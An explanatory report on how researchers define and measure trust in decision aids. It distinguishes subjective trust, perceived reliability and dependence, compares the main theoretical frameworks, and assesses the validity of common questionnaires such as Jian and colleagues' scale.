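# Measuring trust in decision support systems: subjective trust, perceived reliability and behavioural dependence

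## What is a decision support system, and what can "trusting" it mean?

A decision support system, or decision aid, gives a person a recommendation, an alert or an estimate and leaves the final decision to that person. Airport software marks the X-ray images of bags that may contain a banned item, and a screener decides which bags to open. A radiographer looking for a tumour may see a program's assessment next to the scan. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) lists hiring, the choice of a medical treatment and criminal investigation as further uses. An autopilot is different because it acts until somebody stops it, though much of the early research on trust in automation dealt with machines like that.

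A user who ignores a good decision aid gets nothing from it, while one who accepts all its advice accepts its errors too. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have used "trust" to explain why people ignore or accept an aid's advice, but they have measured quite different things under that name.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, describes two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues had people study an algorithm for university admissions, and measured trust with a questionnaire. Explanations raised trust in Lai and Tan's study and left it unchanged in Cheng's, but these results need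 not conflict, because the first study measured behaviour and the second measured what people reported. Wiegmann and colleagues (2001) took a third approach, asking people how reliable an aid was and treating the answer as "subjective trust". *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that those estimates did not match how the same people used the aid.

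### An attitude, an estimate and an action

Researchers most often take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or another person.

Many researchers leave out the part about harm. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient with a mild illness whose doctor proposes a harmless treatment. The patient may be confident in the advice, but so little is at stake that the word "trust" hardly applies. It would apply if the illness were serious and the treatment had bad side effects. Their survey of 83 papers on trust in AI advisers found that only 22 defined trust. Those 22 used 11 different definitions, 3 of which mentioned vulnerability. A laboratory participant who loses nothing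 when the aid errs may therefore be rating something other than trust.

In another well-known definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, point out that many questionnaires mix items of both kinds. Lee and See had a practical reason for defining trust as an attitude. They distinguish a person's beliefs about the machine, the attitude that grows out of those beliefs, the person's intentions, and the person's actions. Workload and self-confidence (the user's belief in their own ability to do the task unaided) also affect intentions and actions, so a researcher who defines trust as either one includes the effects of those other influences in it.

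Perceived reliability is the user's belief about how often the aid is correct. Researchers can compare this estimate with the aid's true reliability, which is the share of a given set of cases in which the aid is correct. They use "calibration" to mean how closely a user's estimate, or a user's trust, matches true reliability. Calibration is easier to check for the estimate because both figures are percentages. It is not obvious what true reliability a trust rating of 5 out of 7 should correspond to.

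Perceived reliability surely contributes to trust, but Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) caution in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* against using estimates of reliability or accuracy alone to measure trust.

Dependence is the behaviour of acting on the aid's advice or switching the aid on, and an observer can record it without asking the user anything. A stated intention to use the aid is only the user's forecast of dependence, which can be wrong. The two are easily confused. For example, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, examines "intended reliance" after use but refers only to "reliance" in its hypothesis.

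### Two hundred bags

An invented example helps distinguish these. An aid screens 200 bags, of which 40 contain a banned item. It flags 32 of those 40 and misses 8. It also raises 24 false alarms among the 160 harmless bags.

| | Banned item | No banned item | All bags | Aid correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 32 | 24 | 56 | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| Aid clears the bag | 8 | 136 | 144 | 136 of 144 (94%) |
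| All bags | 40 | 160 | 200 | 168 of 200 (84%) |

The aid has a true reliability of 84%, but for any particular bag the screener sees either an alarm, which is correct 57% of the time, or a clearance, which is correct 94% of the time. Alarm researchers call these shares the positive and negative predictive values. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, set the two values separately in an experiment modelled on luggage scanning.

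The overall figure can be badly misleading. A device that cleared every bag would be right in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%, but would never find anything. The predictive values also depend on how common banned items are, and one bag in five is far more than at a real checkpoint. Suppose the same aid, catching 80% of banned items and flagging 15% of harmless bags, screened 10,000 bags of which 100 held something banned. It would be right about 85% of the time overall, almost the same as before. But it would raise 1,565 alarms, and only 80 of them, about 5%, would be correct. If researchers ask users "how reliable is the aid?" without saying which of these percentages they mean, the answers will be hard to interpret.

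### Three screeners

Ruth, Omar and Jill all work with the aid from the table.

Ruth correctly estimates that the aid is right about 84% of the time, but she does not trust it. She worries about a weapon getting on board, and she knows that the aid clears 8 of the 40 bags that matter most. True reliability counts every error equally, whereas trust concerns Ruth's goals, for which some errors matter more than others. A manager who knew only her estimate might suppose that she was happy with the aid, and one who knew only her low trust rating might send her accuracy figures she already knows. She might trust the aid if it missed fewer items, or if a clear rule set out who is responsible for a missed item.

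Omar trusts the aid but often does not follow it. The queue is long, and he has time to open only 28 of the 56 flagged bags. If he picks them at random, he will find about 16 of the 32 banned items that the aid flagged. Lee and See note that operators may lack the time to engage automation that they trust and intend to use, or that the effort may outweigh the benefit. Omar's record of searches would look just like that of a sceptic who tosses a coin at each alarm. A manager who saw only this record might spend money on building his trust, which would change nothing because he needs a second person at the search table. A trust survey alone would also mislead the manager, by suggesting that the checkpoint was getting the full benefit of the aid.

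Jill thinks the aid is poor, but her decisions match its advice in all 200 cases because the site's rules require her to open the bags it flags and let the others go. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies on AI advice, note that people may have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly. This can also happen without a rule. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may go along with automation because they have no attention to spare. Jill's employer cannot tell from her record whether she would keep using the aid if the rule lapsed. The record also hides a safety problem. All 8 items that the aid misses get through because Jill, who is there to catch its errors, does not check the bags it clears.

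People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In the interviews for *More Than Accuracy* (2020), a study of object-recognition software, one participant said that he would rely on a system but not trust it. He saw reliance as technical and trust as emotional. He was in the minority. Four participants regarded trusting a system and relying on it as the same thing, and three more saw them as mostly the same or similar. If a questionnaire uses the word "trust", some respondents may therefore answer by thinking about what they do rather than how they feel.

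### Two meanings of "reliance"

Most recent papers on AI advice use "reliance" for any case of acting on the advice, as Raees and Papangelis do. Lee and See use it just as broadly. Research on alarms uses the word more narrowly, following Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which separated two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while the system stays silent.

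Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, use "dependence" as the general term for compliance and reliance. They illustrate the difference with a car that warns of vehicles in the driver's blind spot. A driver complies by pulling back from a lane change when the warning sounds, and relies on the system by completing the change without looking in the mirrors when there is no warning.

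At the checkpoint, compliance means opening the 56 flagged bags, and reliance means letting the other 144 through. A screener has good reason to treat alarms and clearances differently, because alarms are right 57% of the time and clearances 94%. In Meyer's analysis of how people ought to respond, compliance should depend only on the first percentage and reliance only on the second. A measure that combined the two behaviours would hide whether screeners make this distinction.

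Other papers define reliance and compliance differently. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) defines reliance as compliance with an automated recommendation, using one of Meyer's terms to define the other. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one. But when they discuss experimental tasks, they connect reliance with asking and compliance with changing one's decision, which is roughly the reverse.

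From here on, this report uses "dependence" as the general term and gives "compliance" and "reliance" Meyer's meanings, except where a source's own wording matters. Appropriate dependence, which the literature usually calls "appropriate reliance", means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-dependence means following wrong advice, and under-dependence means rejecting right advice.

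### Constructs, correlations and reliable scales

Psychologists call trust a construct, a feature of people that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from something they can observe, such as answers to questions. Researchers usually measure it with a scale, a set of questions whose answers they combine into one score. It is much easier to count the bags a screener opens, but harder to infer from that count what the screener thinks.

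Researchers measure how closely two measures go together with a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. If 100 screeners each have a trust score and a count of flagged bags opened, *r* is positive when those with higher trust scores tend to open more bags. It is +1 when the plotted points all lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 when they show no straight-line trend. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

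Two sets of numbers can be highly correlated without agreeing. Suppose three aids are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a user estimates 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is +1, but every estimate is 20 points too low.

"Reliability" can also mean the consistency of a scale's results, which is separate from how often an aid is right. One form is internal consistency, the extent to which people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Another is test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Lee and See report an internal consistency of 0.76 and a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months for Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire on the general tendency to trust other people.

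Those numbers measure how consistent a scale's scores are, not the percentage of correct answers. An aid with a reliability of 84% is wrong in 16 cases out of 100, whereas a scale with a reliability of 0.84 gives fairly consistent scores. Consistent scores can still be wrong, as when bathroom scales read two kilograms too heavy every morning. Whether a scale measures what it is supposed to measure is a question of validity.

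Low test-retest reliability is ambiguous when the scale measures trust in an aid. Rotter was measuring a lasting trait, which should stay fairly steady over seven months. A screener's attitude to the aid may shift after a single bad miss, so a changed score could reflect a real change in trust. It could also reflect random inconsistency, which tends to pull correlations towards zero. A weak link between trust scores and dependence can therefore mean that trust has little influence on what people do, or that the researchers measured one of the two badly.

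## How do the main frameworks connect trust, perceived reliability and dependence?

A researcher needs some idea of how strong the link between trust and dependence ought to be before interpreting a weak one. Since the late 1980s psychologists and engineers have proposed several frameworks, each a diagram or a list of propositions about what causes what. In most of them, people tend to use the aids they trust, but the frameworks differ on where perceived reliability belongs. Some treat it as part of trust and others as a cause of trust. In one framework it also affects behaviour directly.

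### Perceived reliability as a part of trust

Muir (1987, 1994) was one of the first to study trust in machines and decision aids, and she based her account on theories of trust between people. The sociologist Barber had described trust as the expectation that the world will go on behaving in an orderly way (persistence), that others are good at what they do (technical competence), and that they will put our interests first where they have a duty to (fiduciary responsibility). Muir combined these expectations with Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's work on close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith.

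A screener using the baggage aid would first notice that it reacts to similar bags in similar ways. She would then come to see it as dependable, and eventually have faith in its verdict on a kind of bag she had never seen it handle.

Perceived reliability is hard to separate from trust in Muir's framework, because someone who expects competent and predictable performance already has much of what Muir means by trust. People use a machine they trust and take over from one they distrust, so it matters whether trust is at the right level. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, trace this idea of calibrated trust to Muir.

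In a simulated process-control task, Muir and Moray (1996) found the reverse of the order Muir had proposed, with faith mattering early, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See suggest this happened because the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its performance, so they had grounds for faith before they had grounds for prediction. A thesis by Lee (2020) attributes the faith-first order to Muir's own model, so readers may find both orders credited to her.

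Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) went further than Muir by defining trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the system will perform correctly in a given situation, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). Under this definition, Ruth, the screener, could not know that the aid was right 84% of the time and still not trust it. Her worry about a missed weapon would have to count as something other than trust.

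Madsen and Gregor (2000), writing specifically about computer advice, define trust as the extent to which a user is confident in a decision aid's recommendations and willing to act on them. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a study of robot tutoring, describes the model's five components. Perceived reliability, perceived technical competence and perceived understandability make up cognition-based trust, which depends mostly on how well the system works. Faith and personal attachment make up affect-based trust, which grows through frequent use over a longer period. The model has no separate stages leading from trust to behaviour, because its definition of trust already includes willingness to act.

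According to *Does It Affect You?*, all five components must be high for the user to see the system as trustworthy. An average can hide low scores. A user who scores 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1 has the same average (4.6) as one who scores 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4, even though the first user has no faith in the system despite rating its reliability highly.

Including perceived reliability in trust also guarantees a correlation between them. If the five components vary equally and are uncorrelated, each still correlates with their sum at 1/√5, or about 0.45, because it is part of that sum. This correlation comes from how trust is calculated, so it is not evidence that perceived reliability predicts users' trust.

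*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) makes a related criticism, that the questions on competence and understandability may concern the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works) as much as their trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of advisory AI, still places both reliability and competence inside "cognitive trust".

### The aid compared with working unaided

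An aid that is right 85% of the time is a great help to someone who would manage 70% alone and a hindrance to someone who would manage 95%. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore deny that perceived reliability can predict use directly. In their framework the user compares two estimates, the perceived reliability of the aid ("trust in aid") and the perceived reliability of working unaided ("trust in self"). They call the result the perceived utility of the aid, or relative trust. The simplest way to write the comparison is as a subtraction:

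perceived utility = perceived reliability of the aid − perceived reliability of working unaided

Users lean towards the aid if they rate its performance above their own. Both ratings can be wrong, because people tend to overrate their own performance and often expect near perfection from a machine they have not yet used.

In the team's own experiments, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before starting, students who would get a computer's help expected it to make an average of 14.19 errors in 200 slides (93% correct), while those who would get a previous participant's answers expected 46.17 errors (77% correct).

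Suppose one student's expectation of the computer matches the average. Her other figures are invented. Working alone, she makes 40 errors but believes she makes only 24. The computer makes 20.

| | Aid | Working unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes at the start | 93% | 88% | +5 points |
| What she believes after noticing some of the aid's errors | 85% | 88% | −3 points |
| True reliability | 90% | 80% | +10 points |

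She starts out using the aid and then stops, which doubles her errors from 20 to 40. Telling her only that the aid is right 90% of the time would get her to use it again, but she would think it just 2 points more accurate than she is, because she would still overestimate her own performance.

Because the comparison works as a threshold, an aid may improve considerably without affecting whether a person uses it. If this student's estimate of the aid rose from 60% to 85%, she would still work alone, but she would use the aid if her estimate reached 90%. Across a group, use rises more gradually because people's thresholds differ. If people's estimates of their own reliability were spread evenly between 70% and 90%, nobody would use an aid that they all rated at 65%, and half would use one that they all rated at 80%.

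Dzindolet and colleagues use this to explain why some experimenters found that people depend more on more reliable automation while others found no difference. In one flight simulation, participants relied too heavily on an automated monitor whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time, as long as its reliability stayed constant. Perhaps those participants thought both versions were more reliable than they were themselves. The explanation is a little too convenient, since it can fit either result unless researchers record every participant's estimates of the automation's reliability and their own.

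The framework also includes several other factors that affect behaviour. One is automation bias, the tendency to let the machine's answer replace one's own search for information. Another is effort. A user who thinks the aid is much better than she is may feel dispensable and stop trying, so perceived reliability can also raise dependence by reducing effort. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks reduce effort too, while rewards and penalties increase it and so make people more likely to do the work themselves. People may also want to feel in control, or feel a moral obligation to rely on their own work.

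The slide experiments suggest that these extra routes are needed. When students saw the computer's answer before giving their own, their error rate was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. This pattern held whether the computer was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In other studies, students saw the computer's answer only after responding, and at the end they chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Among those who had learned that the computer did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers, although accurate error counts should have led them to choose the computer's.

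When the experimenters in one of these studies asked for reasons, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others (44% of those with a human helper and 17% of those with a computer) thought a reward should depend on their own work.

Relying on themselves instead of the computer cost the students little, though. They earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. A student who was right 80% of the time, with a computer that was right 90% of the time, would lose 50 cents on average by making that choice. A mild preference for earning the reward themselves would be enough to explain it, so the result is much weaker evidence about how a pilot or a doctor would choose.

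### Perceived reliability as a cause of trust

Lee and See use a sequence of belief, attitude, intention and action, which they took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this sequence, perceived reliability comes one step before trust.

Trust begins with information about the automation, which a person may get by watching it, reading about it or hearing gossip. This information can concern performance (what the automation does, including how reliably), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). People turn it into trust partly by reasoning and partly by analogy, such as judging a new system by its reputation or category. Feelings also affect trust, and Lee and See think that they influence the reasoning more than the reasoning influences them. Two people who think a system is equally reliable can therefore trust it to different degrees.

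Trust combines with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation to produce an intention to rely on it. Curiosity can also matter, because operators sometimes accept worse results for a while to learn how a system behaves. Lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system can stop operators from acting on their intention.

Whether a person uses the automation then determines what they can learn about it. Suppose two operators will switch on an automatic pump controller only if their trust is above 50 on a scale of 100, and they start at 52 and 48. The first switches it on, sees it work well and trusts it more. The second keeps to manual control, never sees it work and has no reason to change her mind. A 4-point difference in initial trust has led to opposite habits. Lee and See suggest that such loops may explain why people's trust in the same automation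 varies so much.

The loop is weaker for decision aids because they show their advice even to people who ignore it, but a user's choices still affect what they learn about an aid's accuracy. A screener who followed all the baggage aid's advice would discover its 24 false alarms but might never hear about the 8 banned items it cleared. She could then believe that the aid often raises false alarms but never misses a banned item.

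Trust also takes time to change. Lee and Moray's analysis of operators' trust over time, which Lee and See adopt, uses a first-order differential equation, in which trust moves towards its new level at a speed proportional to the distance left. Suppose a fault causes an operator's trust to start falling from 80 towards 50, with a time constant of ten trials. Trust would be about 61 after ten trials, 63% of the way to its new level, and about 54 after twenty. A questionnaire given soon after the fault would therefore mostly reflect the operator's trust before it.

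*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that most citations of Lee and See's paper are for its terms for describing well-matched trust. Besides calibration, these include resolution (how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability) and specificity (whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole). A study that cites Lee and See has therefore not necessarily tested their causal sequence.

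Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of people using automation and divided trust into three layers according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances, such as workload and risk, and with the person's current state, including self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system before using it and what they learn by using it. Perceived reliability affects trust mainly through this learned layer. Hoff and Bashir also argue that trust guides behaviour more strongly under some conditions, such as when users are free to decide for themselves.

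An experiment by Wang and Benbasat (2008), in *Attributions of Trust in Decision Support Technologies*, shows that initial trust can have many sources. They asked users of an online shopping adviser to explain in writing why they did or did not trust it. Trust was higher among people whose reasons drew on knowledge of the adviser, their interaction with it, a calculation of its costs and benefits, or their own disposition to trust. An estimate of the adviser's accuracy alone would not have captured most of these reasons.

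Meeßen, Thielsch and Hertel (2020) separate the stages more sharply in *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)*, which concerns the software that managers use to collect and analyse company data. A user first judges whether the system is trustworthy, meaning reliable, functional, helpful and a source of credible information. This judgement and the user's general disposition to trust technology together produce trust, which the researchers define as a willingness to depend on the system and be vulnerable to it. Trust partly determines the intention to use the system, which partly determines use. Experience with the system then changes the judgement of trustworthiness, which comes to influence trust more, while the general disposition influences it less.

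Perceived risk weakens the link between trust and intention. For example, a manager may trust a sales forecast and still recheck it by hand because a mistake would damage her career. Work rules and lack of autonomy weaken the link between intention and use. Jill is an extreme case because the site's rules required her to follow the baggage aid.

Meeßen and colleagues reject Lee and See's description of trust as an attitude because they consider attitudes too stable to change after events such as a faulty software update. But Lee and See also describe trust as changing with experience, so much of this dispute is about the word "attitude". Meeßen and colleagues' separation of trust from perceived trustworthiness is more useful, because it allows for people who rate a system highly but are unwilling to depend on it. The distinction is hard to use in research, though, because Meeßen and colleagues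 knew of no extensively tested questionnaire that measured trust in their sense.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Where perceived reliability belongs | What besides trust can change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Muir (1987, 1994) | Part of trust, within the expectation of competent and predictable performance | Little; the account is mainly about trust itself |
| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | Part of trust, as one of five components | Not covered; willingness to act is in the definition of trust |
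| Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) | The same as "trust in aid", which the user compares with "trust in self"; also a separate route through reduced effort | Automation bias, wish for control, moral obligation, fatigue, other tasks, rewards and penalties |
| Lee and See (2004) | A cause of trust, as information about performance | Workload, self-confidence, risk, effort and curiosity affect intention; lack of time and set-up errors affect action |
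| Hoff and Bashir (2015) | A cause of trust, mainly through learning | Conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between trust and behaviour, such as freedom to decide |
| Meeßen and colleagues (2020) | A cause of trust, within perceived trustworthiness | Risk, social norms, habits, work rules and autonomy |

### Where the predictions differ

If perceived reliability affects behaviour only by way of trust, it should not help to predict dependence among people who trust the aid equally. Lee and See's sequence implies this. Suppose that perceived reliability correlates with trust at 0.6, and trust correlates with dependence at 0.5. With straight-line relationships and no other connection between them, perceived reliability should correlate with dependence at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the researcher finds 0.45 instead, the correlation that remains after holding trust constant is

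(0.45 − 0.30) / √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)] = 0.22

and perceived reliability must have some other connection with dependence.

A poor trust scale can produce the same sort of result by accident. Suppose the true correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30, so perceived reliability is linked to dependence only through trust, but random error makes up 30% of the variation in trust scores. The correlations involving trust shrink, and holding the scores constant no longer holds trust constant. This leaves a correlation of about 0.11 between perceived reliability and dependence, which in a large enough study would be statistically significant and look like a separate route.

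The test makes less sense for frameworks that treat perceived reliability as part of trust. In Madsen and Gregor's model, two people with the same total trust can differ in perceived reliability only if the one who rates reliability higher scores lower on another component, such as faith. The test would then show whether reliability matters more than the other components. In Cohen and colleagues' framework, holding trust constant also holds perceived reliability constant, so its separate effect cannot be tested.

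Meeßen and colleagues are less clear about whether perceived trustworthiness affects intention only through trust. None of their propositions includes a direct path from perceived trustworthiness to intention, but they describe trust as mediating only part of the effect, citing Komiak and Benbasat's experiment on shopping advice.

The frameworks differ on whether users' self-confidence affects their trust in an aid. Suppose researchers give users flattering feedback about their unaided work and say nothing about the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues would expect them to depend on the aid less, even though its perceived reliability had not changed. Lee and See would also expect less dependence, with trust staying about the same. Hoff and Bashir count self-confidence among the influences on situational trust, so they would expect trust ratings to change too. Lee and See cite an analysis by Lee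 and Moray in which trust and self-confidence were independent, which favours treating them as separate.

The frameworks also differ on the effects of risk. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that heavy penalties for failure make people work harder and use the aid less. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had switched off their automated systems. Meeßen and colleagues expect higher risk to weaken the influence of trust on intention. However, their model builds on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's, in which a person takes a risk only if trust exceeds the perceived risk, and that rule leads to a different pattern.

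If trust scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people used an aid whenever their score exceeded its risk, 90% would use it at a risk of 10, 50% at a risk of 50 and 10% at a risk of 90. The correlation between trust and use would be about 0.52 at risks of 10 and 90, and 0.87 at a risk of 50. Trust would completely determine behaviour in all three cases, but the correlation would be lower at the extremes because almost everyone would do the same thing. Raising the risk from 10 to 50 would therefore strengthen the correlation, whereas Meeßen and colleagues would expect it to weaken.

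To find out which pattern holds, researchers would have to vary the real stakes, such as how much money a participant loses when the aid is wrong. Asking people how risky the aid seems would not be enough. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* treats lower perceived risk as a result of higher cognitive trust. If that is right, people who report low risk will often be those who already trust the aid.

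## How do questionnaires measure trust, and how valid are they?

The frameworks disagree about whether perceived reliability is part of trust, and anyone who writes a trust questionnaire takes a position on this when choosing its items. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most common questionnaire by far is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

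### How Jian and colleagues built their scale

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, the technical report behind the 2000 article, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed their scale from words related to trust and distrust, whereas earlier researchers had mostly written their questions from theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words had anything to do with trust, and supplied 38 more in their own descriptions of trust and distrust. The researchers discarded irrelevant and ambiguous words, leaving 96. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and the researchers kept 30 words with strong ratings. Another 30 people rated how similar those words were, covering all 435 possible pairs, but only ten of them did so with automated systems in mind.

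The researchers then sorted the words into 12 clusters using cluster analysis, which groups things that people rate as similar, and wrote a statement for each cluster. "Beware" formed its own cluster and became "I am wary of the system". "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" formed another, which became "The system is reliable". That statement could just as easily have been "The system is trustworthy", which would have left the scale with one fewer item about perceived reliability.

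Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five are unfavourable: the system is deceptive, it is underhanded, its actions will cause harm, and the respondent is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven are favourable and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. To get a single trust score, researchers subtract each unfavourable rating from 8, then average the results with the seven favourable ratings.

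Nobody in these studies rated a system they had used. Jian and colleagues left it to later researchers to check whether scores fall when a system gets worse.

### Other scales, and what their items are about

*Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* reprints Madsen and Gregor's scale in full. The scale has 25 items, five for each component of their model. The faith items include believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct. Some of the attachment items are about liking the system.

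Muir had people answer four questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The questions covered how predictable the system is from moment to moment, how far the user can count on it to do its job, how much faith the user has that it will cope with future situations, and how much the user trusts it overall. Muir and Moray later used only two questions, in which people rated their trust on a 100-point scale and their confidence in that rating. According to Kohn and colleagues, many researchers who borrowed this measure left out the second question.

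The Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items about how well the respondent understands the system and how well the system performs. Kohn and colleagues classify it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, so in Lee and See's sequence it measures the beliefs that lead to trust. A high score is a reason to expect trust, but someone like Ruth, who knows what the baggage aid can do and still does not trust it, could also score highly.

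The Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS), a newer published scale from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), consists of three of Jian's statements, about whether the person is confident in the system, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. But Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often use their own questions, frequently just one about how much the person trusts the system.

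The table sorts some of the items by subject to show how mixed these questionnaires are. It includes Ross (2008) because one of her questions measures perceived reliability and almost nothing else.

| Item | Where it comes from | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the system" | Jian and colleagues; S-TIAS | Trust |
| "Overall how much do you trust the system?" | Muir | Trust |
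| "The system is reliable" | Jian and colleagues; S-TIAS | Perceived reliability |
| "The system performs reliably" | Madsen and Gregor | Perceived reliability |
| Percentage of responses that were correct | Ross | Perceived reliability |
| "I would follow the system's recommendation" | Intention questions in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* | Intended use |
| Believing the system rather than oneself when uncertain | Madsen and Gregor | Trust and intended use |
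| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian and colleagues | Past experience |

Ruth might give "The system is reliable" a 6, "I am confident in the system" a 3 and "I can trust the system" a 2. Her S-TIAS score is the average of the three, 3.7, which is close to the middle of the scale. A researcher who saw only that score would not know that she thinks the system is reliable but has little trust in it.

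The overlap also inflates correlations. Suppose a researcher gives people the S-TIAS and separately asks them what percentage of the time the aid is right. The three S-TIAS items vary equally and each pair correlates at 0.5. The percentage estimate correlates at 0.8 with the reliability item and at 0.4 with each of the other two. Its correlation with the full S-TIAS score is then

(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / √(3 + 6 × 0.5) = 0.65

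and its correlation with a score from the confidence and trust items alone is

(0.4 + 0.4) / √(2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.46

Including the reliability item raises the variation that the trust score appears to share with perceived reliability from 21% to 43%. One item has less effect on a 12-item average such as Jian's scale, but that scale also includes "The system is dependable".

Dropping the reliability item before calculating the correlation may do little to solve this problem. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed Jian questionnaires from US Army experiments in which people worked with software to find targets. Ratings of "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.88, or 0.91 when each of 91 people counted only once. When two items correlate this strongly, removing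 one hardly changes the score. The correlations would look similar whether these people's trust depended on how often the software was right or they gave all the positive items much the same rating.

### What makes a questionnaire valid

Content validity means that the items cover the whole construct and nothing else. Lee and See's definition of trust includes the user's goals, uncertainty and the possibility of harm, but only one of Jian's 12 statements mentions harm. Vereschak and colleagues found similar gaps in studies of AI advice, which do not fully build vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude into their experiments and measures.

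A questionnaire's items may not match the definition of trust that accompanies them. Körber's 19-item scale comes with a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. But the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), which checks the scale against published guidelines, marks it down because the final items do not capture that definition. Körber's scale still gets 62%. The same database gives Jian's scale 46%, or 6 of 13 guidelines, partly because the 2000 article neither defined trust nor reported any test of reliability or validity. These percentages reflect how carefully the developers built and documented their scales, not how accurate the questionnaire scores are.

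Researchers check convergent validity by testing whether scores correlate with measures of related things, such as another trust scale. For discriminant validity, scores should correlate less with measures of different things, such as the person's mood. A scale that passes only the convergent test might be measuring general approval. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast something else, such as what people intend to do or actually do.

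Factor analysis uses the correlations between all the items to find out how many separate things they measure. In Wright and colleagues' larger set of questionnaires, after reverse-scoring the unfavourable statements, "deceptive" correlated with "underhanded" at 0.76, and "confident" with "trust" at 0.81. But "deceptive" correlated with "confident" at only 0.36. If all four items measured one thing equally well, the three correlations should have been similar. The pattern suggests two underlying influences, or factors, one on "deceptive" and "underhanded" and the other on "confident" and "trust".

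In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the correlations between items to choose the number of factors. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they specify in advance which items belong to which factors, then calculate how well this pattern reproduces the correlations. Among the several measures of fit, the RMSEA, which measures misfit, should be below 0.06, and the CFI, which compares the pattern with one in which no items are related, should be at least 0.95.

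Scharowski and colleagues used these methods to test Jian's scale on AI, changing "system" to "AI" in each statement. Each of their 1,485 American participants watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other badly. In the bad versions, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot claimed that 50 was bigger than 5,000.

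| | One factor | Two factors (trust and distrust) | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | at least 0.95 |

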